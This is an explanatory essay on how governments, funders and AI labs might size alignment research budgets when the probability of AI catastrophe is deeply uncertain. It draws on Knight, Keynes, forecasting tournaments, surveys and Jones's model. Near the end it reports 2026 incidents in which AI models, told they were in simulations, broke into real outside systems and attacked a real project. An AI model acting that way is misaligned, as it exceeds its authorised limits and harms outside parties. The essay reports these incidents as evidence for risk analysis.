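# Sizing investment in AI alignment research when the probability of catastrophe cannot be estimated

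## The budgeting problem and the terms it needs

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Governments, philanthropic funders and AI companies pay for it partly because a highly capable system that pursued some other goal might cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. How much of this research is worth funding depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the research would lower that likelihood. Nobody knows either quantity. Published estimates of the likelihood differ by orders of magnitude, and some critics call them meaningless. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of a regulated AI company, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

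Alignment research is one part of safety work, which also includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing, and other work that lowers the risk from AI systems. Gan's model covers safety research in this wider sense.

### Who has to choose a number

A government chooses what share of national income to give up to reduce the risk from AI. In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, people consume somewhat less for a number of years to lower the chance of extinction. Giving up one percent of US GDP would mean more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), an article on Jones's work from Stanford's business school.

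A philanthropic funder has a limited endowment, so money granted to alignment research can't go to malaria prevention, for example, or be saved for a later year. In an AI company, or "lab", the scarce resource is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. A chip running a safety experiment cannot serve a customer or train the next model at the same time. Gan's lab divides its compute among paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. In the paper's numerical scenario, capability research at full speed takes half the compute and safety research takes 5 percent.

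Sensible purchases also differ between labs and funders. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that labs invest in safety and evaluation infrastructure that grows with capability, and that funders pay for research to reduce the uncertainties that decisions depend on.

Legislatures, foundations and AI labs all set a budget for alignment research, whether or not they mean to. A legislature that appropriates nothing has set its budget at zero, and so has a foundation that spends nothing this year while it waits for better evidence. A lab whose managers never discuss the matter still divides its chips between alignment research and other work. Rejecting every probability estimate does not avoid the choice. A finance minister who concludes that forecasts of AI catastrophe are worthless loses one argument for a large budget, but also loses the familiar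 argument for no budget, that the risk is too small to bother with. "Too small" is a judgement of probability too. The minister could still defend zero by holding that public money should go only to demonstrated dangers. That position is respectable, but it is also a rule for deciding in ignorance, and it needs a defence against other such rules, such as guarding against the worst outcome.

### Probability and expected value

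"Probability" has two relevant meanings. The first is frequency, the share of cases in which something happens, such as the share of people of a given age who die within a year. A frequency is always a number, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one.

In the second sense, probability is a degree of belief. John Maynard Keynes, in the chapter *The Measurement of Probabilities* of his 1921 book, wrote of "degrees of rational belief" and took them to express how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. He thought the evidence might be too thin to fix a number. Frank Ramsey, replying to Keynes a few years later in *Truth and Probability*, set the frequency theory aside and developed a logic of partial belief. He proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. By this method, anyone willing to bet can supply a number for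 nearly anything.

A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent is reporting a degree of belief. Such figures are easy to obtain, but people dispute whether the evidence justifies them, and so whether they should influence spending.

Any such figure also needs a time period. Gan calculates that if a recurring danger has a 1 percent chance of causing catastrophe each month, given that none has happened yet, the chance over a year is about 11 percent. So a "1 percent risk" can mean very different things in two documents that use different periods.

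The standard way to turn probabilities into a decision is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each v is the value of one outcome and each p is its probability. If a town has a one-in-ten chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage, its expected loss is $5 million. A barrier that halves the chance of the flood saves an expected $2.5 million, so it is worth building for $2 million. If the chance of the flood were one in a thousand, the same barrier would save an expected $25,000 and would not be worth building at that price. The town can use its flood records to tell which case it is in, but without a probability it could not calculate the expected saving.

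### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) objected that the everyday word "risk" covers both what people can measure and what they cannot. Knight kept "risk" for the measurable kind, which "is not in effect an uncertainty at all", and "uncertainty" for the rest. The purpose was to explain profit. Businesses can plan around a known chance, so in a perfectly competitive market it produces neither profit nor loss. Lasting profit, Knight argued, has to come from what nobody can calculate. The distinction is now used far beyond that problem, and "Knightian uncertainty" means a situation in which people can list the outcomes but cannot attach justified probabilities to them.

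Keynes (1921) argues in *A Treatise on Probability* that insurers can quote a rate without measuring a probability. He was answering the objection that underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure against practically anything, and so must be able to put a number on any probability. His example was the American presidential election of 1912. In August of that year, Lloyd's quoted 60 percent to insure against a win by Wilson, 30 percent against Taft and 20 percent against Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110 percent, so a broker who sold equal amounts of each policy was sure of a 10 percent profit whoever won. The rates only had to cover the broker and attract customers, and later changes in them would depend largely on how many people applied for each policy.

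Keynes also thought that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, because the two pieces of evidence have no common scale. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe is similarly mixed. It includes theoretical arguments, tests on present systems and forecasters' track records, and there is no agreed rule for weighing these against one another.

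Writers on this subject often quote Keynes's line that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". It comes from a later article, *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), which contrasts roulette, where the chances are known, with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, or the obsolescence of a new invention. Keynes then turned directly to the problem facing anyone who has to set a budget. People have to act, so they behave as if they had a proper list of advantages and disadvantages, "each multiplied by its appropriate probability, waiting to be summed".

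Not everyone accepts that the distinction is real. If Ramsey is right that bets reveal a number for every belief, then a decision-maker always has probabilities, however poor, and can always compute an expected value. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, describes the denial of Knightian uncertainty as a standard view in economics and rejects it, adding that Knightian uncertainty may affect problems involving AI. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since people can produce a number under pressure even when the evidence favours no particular number. For a public budget, the evidence seems to matter more, because officials have to justify the figure to people who would have bet differently.

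### Deep uncertainty and its levels

The later term "deep uncertainty" is broader. It belongs to a tradition of policy analysis that includes work at RAND, an American research organisation, where Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed methods for choosing long-term policies under such conditions in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the model of how the system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so a government that has to listen to two experts faces deep uncertainty if each gives a precise but different probability.

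Spending on alignment research meets every part of the definition. There is no agreed model of how research reduces risk. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe conflict. People also disagree about values, most obviously about whether to count only those alive now or also the future generations that extinction would prevent.

Uncertainty also comes in degrees. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of decision methods for such cases, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) note that the field has no agreed classification and describe an influential one by Walker and colleagues from 2003. Its first level below full certainty is statistical uncertainty, where good frequency data exist, as they might for chip failures in a data centre. The next is scenario uncertainty, where people can describe a range of outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to say how probable each one is. For example,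 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it plausible that, in the years to 2030, AI progress will stop near present levels, slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically. The third level is recognised ignorance, where even the scenarios lack a scientific basis, and the last is total uncertainty, where people do not know that they do not know.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for cases in which the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single one. Someone who can defend "between 1 and 10 percent" but nothing more precise is in that position.

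The lowest levels raise a difficulty that no list of scenarios can resolve. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, uses Kay and King's phrase "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Under Knightian uncertainty, by contrast, the list of outcomes is complete and only the probabilities are unknown.

### A running example with twelve futures

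A single numerical example lets us compare decision methods on the same choice. A government has three options for the next ten years: spend nothing extra on alignment research (existing spending continues), adopt a small budget of 0.1 percent of GDP a year, or adopt a large one of 1 percent a year. All costs and losses are in years of GDP. Ignoring growth and discounting, the small budget costs 0.01 in total and the large one 0.10.

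The example values the loss from a catastrophe at 120 times annual GDP. This is Jones's rough figure for the remaining lives of people now alive. It is $7.5 million per person, discounted over ten years and divided by average annual consumption, which Jones's model equates with GDP. Actual US GDP per person is about 50% higher than consumption per person, so dividing by GDP would give a figure closer to 80. The figure leaves out future generations. It is also an estimate of the loss from death, and the example simplifies by applying it to a permanent loss of human control too.

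If the government spends nothing extra, the risk of catastrophe over the ten years may be 0.01, 0.38, 3 or 12 percent. The lowest value represents a sceptic. The other three are based on forecasts from a 2022 tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. However, those forecasts run to 2100, and the one behind the 12 percent covers a broader event than extinction. Some people would use much higher values. In Gan's scenario, a rapid, unregulated advance carries a 75 percent chance of losing control.

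Effectiveness is the fraction of the risk that a budget removes. The large budget may reduce the risk by 20 percent, reduce it by 5 percent, or increase it by 5 percent, for instance because the research also helps labs build more capable systems sooner. The small budget is a tenth the size but has a quarter of the effect in each case, because the example assumes diminishing returns, with the best projects funded first.

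| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss from a catastrophe | 120 |
| Total cost of nothing extra | 0 |
| Total cost of the small budget | 0.01 |
| Total cost of the large budget | 0.10 |
| Ten-year risk with nothing extra | 0.01%, 0.38%, 3% or 12% |
| Effectiveness of the large budget | 20%, 5% or −5% |
| Effectiveness of the small budget | 5%, 1.25% or −1.25% |

Four levels of risk and three levels of effectiveness make twelve futures. In each of them, the loss from an option is:

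loss = cost + (1 − effectiveness) × risk × 120

With no extra spending, cost and effectiveness are both zero. The inputs are illustrative, and the twelve futures are not a forecast. They are an example of scenario uncertainty as described above, a complete list of futures with no probabilities assigned to them. The formula does use a probability within each future, since risk × 120 is an expected loss. A strict critic could object to that too, but the example needs some way to represent one future as more dangerous than another. It leaves open which of the twelve futures the government is in.

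In the futures with a 3 percent risk, the large budget is the best option if the research works well and the worst if it backfires. Spending nothing extra means a loss of 3.6. If the research works well, the small budget reduces the loss to 3.43 and the large budget reduces it to 2.98. If the research backfires, the small budget raises the loss to about 3.66 and the large budget raises it to 3.88.

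## Judging whether a probability estimate can be used

The running example has four levels of risk, ranging 1,200-fold from 0.01 percent to 12 percent. To decide which of them deserve any weight, a government can ask whoever supplied a number four questions. Does the number come from a record of similar events? If not, does it come from a tested model of how the catastrophe would happen? Has the forecaster done well on similar questions? Do forecasters who disagree move closer together after hearing each other's reasons? A yes to either of the first two questions is a reason to trust the number itself, while the other two can only give reasons to trust the people who produced it.

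The estimate also has to be for the catastrophe in question. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for each of 24 AI risks, even assuming practical mitigations. Those risks include environmental harm and unemployment, so the figures are a poor guide to the probability of extinction or loss of control.

### Past cases and models

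*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, makes the most detailed case against using such numbers in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and the forecaster's own judgment. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

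Induction needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster calculates a frequency. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, though a very large one.

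An event without precedent can still have a usable probability if there is a good theory of it. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't address the risk of losing control of it.

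Others build a model from smaller judgments. Rose Hadshar, in a summary of AI forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute, cites one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the period to 2070. Carlsmith gave 65 percent to powerful planning systems becoming feasible, 80 percent to strong incentives to build them, 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65 percent to some of them seeking power in ways that do enormous damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them gives his probability for all four, about 14 percent.

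In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. A scientific barrier might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. Catastrophe occurs only if all four protections fail.

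If each of the four layers has a 10 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. With a 25 percent chance at each layer it is 0.39 percent, with 42 percent it is 3.1 percent, and with 59 percent it is 12 percent. These are very close to the four levels in the running example. People whose estimates differ by a factor of about six at each layer therefore differ by a factor of about 1,200 on the overall risk, even though each separate estimate may look reasonable.

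A well-known weakness of layered models is that the layers may fail together. Suppose each of four layers has a 25 percent chance of failing, but there is a 5 percent chance of a sudden jump in capability that defeats them all at once. If each layer's overall chance of failing stays at 25 percent, the risk rises from 0.39 percent to about 5.2 percent. The list of layers may also be incomplete, and including an overlooked way to survive would lower the figure.

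No one has tested the inputs either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also uses four component probabilities, for which it reports no known expert estimates. It uses rough values chosen to reproduce the totals experts had already announced, so those values can't serve as evidence for the totals. In one scenario, 0.95 and three values of 0.8 produce a risk of 73 percent, close to the 70 percent listed for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

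A layered model helps a funder see what a grant might change. Alignment research works mainly on the third layer. If the research cuts that layer's chance of failing by a fifth and leaves the other layers unchanged, the total risk also falls by a fifth, whether it started at 0.01 percent or 12 percent.

### Four months of argument

Without a reference class or a tested theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. The most thorough attempt to collect and improve such judgments on AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant fields. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organisers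 paid prizes for persuasive explanations.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more when those predictions were accurate.

The median forecasts for AI, as Hadshar reports them, were:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
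|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The medians don't show how widely the answers varied. For extinction by 2100, a quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25 percent or less and a quarter answered 12 percent or more. Among superforecasters, a quarter answered 1 percent or more, and the bottom quarter's answers were too close to zero to read off a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor say the top quarter of experts and the bottom quarter of superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

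Four months of discussion, with payments for persuading the other side, did little to narrow the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if the participants had been patiently weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, about events so distant that nobody risked the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

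The two sides' failure to converge suggests that little of their disagreement came from one side lacking facts the other could supply, though it does not show which side was wrong. A government would therefore probably gain little by convening the same people again. In 2023, a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptical and 11 concerned forecasters to find out what divided them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of the disagreement stemmed from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

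The two groups may also not have been typical. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of a million when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but had no test to cite. Even an effect a thousandth as large would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

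### What a track record can tell us

If the arguments cannot settle the matter, perhaps past accuracy can. The blogger Scott Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 percent, and in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* he describes his discomfort that both groups' estimates were so much lower. Should someone in his position defer to them?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability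 of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

The data don't show that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk are also wrong. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy had almost no correlation with a person's view of long-run risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

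Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that track records cannot help with rare risks. They compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so it overstates every rarer risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. They then ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95 percent sure that F is more accurate.

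One common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. F's average advantage under this rule is about ε²/4 per forecast, where ε is the lowest figure that G will state. With ε = 0.01, the advantage is 0.000025. Individual scores vary much more than this by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. In an average over N forecasts, luck has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). It shrinks to the size of F's advantage when

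N ≈ 0.1 / 0.000025² ≈ 160 million

The Brier score, which uses squared errors, is even less sensitive. F's advantage is about ε³/3, so N is nearly a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor give the same orders of magnitude, a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record.

That conclusion seems too strong. In the example, F and G forecast different events, so either may get easier questions. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, and most of the luck cancels out because F and G get identical scores except on the rare events. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule, of which about 1,000 would be rare events. A direct test needs even fewer. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance and none happens, that result had only a 5 percent chance by their own estimates.

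We can detect that someone exaggerates rare risks if we can check their estimates for a few hundred rare events that call for the same kind of judgment. Nobody has such a collection for AI catastrophe, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

Scoring can also push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that unsure forecasters therefore report the high end of their range, though the rule actually rewards them for reporting the mean of the range, which may be well above its middle. This doesn't obviously distort a budget, because a person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 3 percent should use about 1.5 percent when calculating expected value.

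### The newest surveys

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people than the tournament did, but require much less effort from each. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples the figure. The same paper reports that audience members at an event at Harvard, who answered a similar question before it began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

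*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from an even wider contrast, between the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who considers it effectively zero. Its survey found that the experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. This correlation could arise because learning the arguments makes people worry or because worried people seek them out.

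The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, respondents estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and at 1, 5 and 10 percent by the same years if it is rapid.

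These answers are more useful to a government than a single figure, because by 2030 it will be clear which assumption was closer to the truth. They also resemble the answers of the tournament's AI experts, who gave 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100 for nearly the same event. This similarity is not confirmation, because the newer forecasters had no better record of similar catastrophes to work from.

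Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence unless they reached their views independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than human experts give. But language models learn from heavily overlapping text, including published estimates of this risk, so their agreement may reflect only which numbers are published most often.

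Warnings from inside the industry became more frequent in 2026. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported one that included a numerical probability. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A finance ministry learns about as much from his warning as from the numerical one. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People with quite different estimates of the risk could share that policy preference.

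### What the critics would have governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize restrictions on AI development, which they think need a justification that reasonable people could not reject. They recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Funding for alignment research could meet this standard if the research also made ordinary AI products more reliable, but not if its only benefit was a lower chance of extinction.

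One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should be helpful on balance in that case too. That seems right for research funding, which costs money but takes away nobody's freedom. Another reader argued that a probability is useful for policy only if it comes with a stated assumption about what people will do in the meantime. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so there is no clear "no mitigation" case to measure from. The running example avoids this problem by defining its risks as those with existing spending and nothing extra, but few published forecasts specify such a baseline.

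By November 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. On risk, they favour a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They set out their position in four theses, none of which gives a probability of catastrophe. The theses still affect how a funder divides a budget, because the more of a given sum goes to resilience, the less is left for alignment research.

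### Replies in defence of rough numbers

Defenders of probability estimates reply that any choice of budget implies a number. A government that turns down the large budget behaves as if the risk were below the break-even probability. This is true only if the research works. A government that fears a 3 percent risk but expects the research to backfire would also turn the budget down. A budget choice depends on beliefs about both risk and effectiveness, so we can't infer the belief about risk without assuming one about effectiveness.

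A better reply is that rough probabilities can still be coherent and useful. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that unique events can, in principle, be given probabilities. Coherent probabilities are consistent with each other, so extinction by 2050, for example, can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. Coherence is a weak test, though, since estimates of zero and 99 percent can both pass it.

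Whether a probability estimate is useful depends on the decision. The tournament's participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce various existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, as Hadshar reports, although their median estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed by a factor of eight. A funder choosing between AI and pandemics may therefore not need to know which group is right. Choosing between AI and malaria treatment is harder, because it depends on the size of the AI risk as well as its rank among existential risks.

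Incidents in 2026 provided a different kind of evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The UK's AI Security Institute replayed a separate incident in which a model had attacked a real software project. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

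These incidents bear on one step in the layered models. They show that a capable system pursuing an assigned task can cause unauthorised harm outside its test environment. They provide very little evidence about how often a catastrophe would follow. Nobody has published the number of comparable tests that passed without trouble, so the rate of break-ins cannot be calculated. Even that rate would leave out the later steps, such as whether people could detect and stop the system.

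Suppose, generously, that such incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, someone who started with a 3 percent probability of catastrophe should raise it to about 8.5 percent, and someone who started at 0.01 percent should raise it to 0.03 percent. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of nearly 300.

### Recording what nobody knows

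When the evidence does not justify a single number, the simplest alternative is an interval, such as the 0.25 to 12 percent that covers the middle half of estimates from the tournament's AI experts. A confidence interval around the median instead shows how much the median might change with a different sample of forecasters, and leaves out how unsure each forecaster was. In the tournament's results for total extinction risk, the upper ends of these confidence intervals were only two to five times the lower ends.

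A set of probabilities can preserve more detail by keeping each number with its assumptions. For example, the panel's estimates of 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid form a set of two. Some decision rules use such sets directly, for instance by guarding against the worst probability in the set.

A third method separates what the evidence supports from what it merely fails to rule out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains it with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a *belief* of 1/6 that you will roll a star, not the 1/3 you might infer from the sides you have seen, because only one of the six sides definitely has a star. The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack one. The gap between belief and plausibility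 exists because you haven't seen the other three sides. If you had, both would equal the ordinary probability.

CSET recommends that policymakers ask two extra questions about any AI risk: how strong is the evidence that it will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Suppose a government asks three advisers these questions about a catastrophe in the next ten years. Each adviser divides 100 points between evidence for, evidence against, and undecided.

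| Adviser | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.01 | 99.99 | 0 |
| Concerned researcher | 3 | 88 | 9 |
| Critic of all such estimates | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 1.0 | 62.7 | 36.3 |

Belief in a catastrophe is 1 percent. Plausibility, which is 100 percent minus the evidence against, is about 37 percent. If a catastrophe would cost 120 years of GDP, the expected loss is between 1.2 and 45 years of GDP. If the government had required a single probability from each person, the critic might have said 50 percent for lack of a better answer, which would have raised the average to about 18 percent. Leaving the critic out would have given 1.5 percent. The wide range is less convenient than either average, but it represents what the three said more fairly.

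This approach is limited because the points are still judgments, and Narayanan and Kapoor could ask where the 88 came from. Averaging is also only one way to combine the advisers' views. Dempster's rule, another standard method, would give the same answer whether or not the critic is included.

*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* proposes almost the same format from the perspective of people who worry about AI. It suggests reporting a claim as X percent true, Y percent false and Z percent Knightian uncertainty, so that listeners can discuss the reasons without first agreeing on how much anyone can know about the future. One reader objected in the comments that the Z percent should not reassure anybody, because if your model of AI is wrong, you fall back on whatever you would have believed without it, which may be no more optimistic.

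### Scenarios and underwriters

All these formats require an existing list of what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* proposes a way to lengthen that list. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process repeats. Each round adds some events that have never happened and that nobody had previously imagined. Keeping the teams separate matters because someone who writes a vivid story is badly placed to judge how likely it is.

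The model comes from insurance. Total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each event, so the expected total is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. The paper's precedent is a US programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, with a specified wind speed and direction.

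The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers estimate how much they would lose in the attack but not how likely it is. The probability is harder to estimate, and as Keynes observed of Lloyd's, an underwriter can quote a workable price without knowing it. The method suits extinction particularly badly, since nobody would be left to make a claim. It looks more promising for smaller disasters. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such events do occur, they will begin to provide the track record that estimates of larger ones now lack.

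| State of the evidence | Example | Input it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Long record of similar events | Car accidents | A single probability |
| No direct record, but a tested theory | Large asteroid impacts | A single probability with a margin of error |
| Forecasters with a record on similar questions | AI benchmark results | A provisional probability, with regular scoring |
| Forecasters still far apart after discussion | Extinction by AI before 2100 | A set of probabilities |
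| Some evidence each way, much of it missing | Loss of control within ten years | Belief and plausibility |
| A mechanism observed, number of trials unknown | Break-ins during tests in 2026 | A step in a scenario, without a rate |
| Outcomes that nobody has yet described | New kinds of AI catastrophe | Written scenarios, without probabilities at first |

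## Calculating expected value and the break-even probability

A government that accepts some probability of catastrophe, even provisionally, can calculate how much spending that probability justifies. The economist Charles Jones's model is the most detailed published calculation of this kind. In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and mitigation, which is any spending that lowers the risk of extinction by AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The main results count only benefits to people alive today.

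Moving a dollar from consumption to mitigation is worthwhile as long as it adds more in expected future life than it takes away in present enjoyment. At the best budget the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here u′(c) is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less, −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction from one more dollar of mitigation, and βV is the value of remaining life, discounted to the present. Economists call this a first-order condition. Rearranging it gives a formula for s, the share of income that should go to mitigation:

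s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity measures how well the spending works. It is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. The risk is 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million, a standard figure in US safety regulation, divided by average consumption of $56,000 a year, which makes about 180. So the right-hand side is

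0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or roughly 1.8 percent of GDP. The least certain of the three factors is the elasticity. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, put two question marks over the step that sets it at 0.01. It also changes with the amount spent, so the formula is a rough guide to the size of the answer.

### The full model

For the main results, Jones replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. One year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, bringing the total risk to 0.75 percent, and each further year's GDP would halve what remained of it. Jones then uses the model to calculate the best share of GDP to spend each year until the danger arrives.

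| Case | Best budget, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
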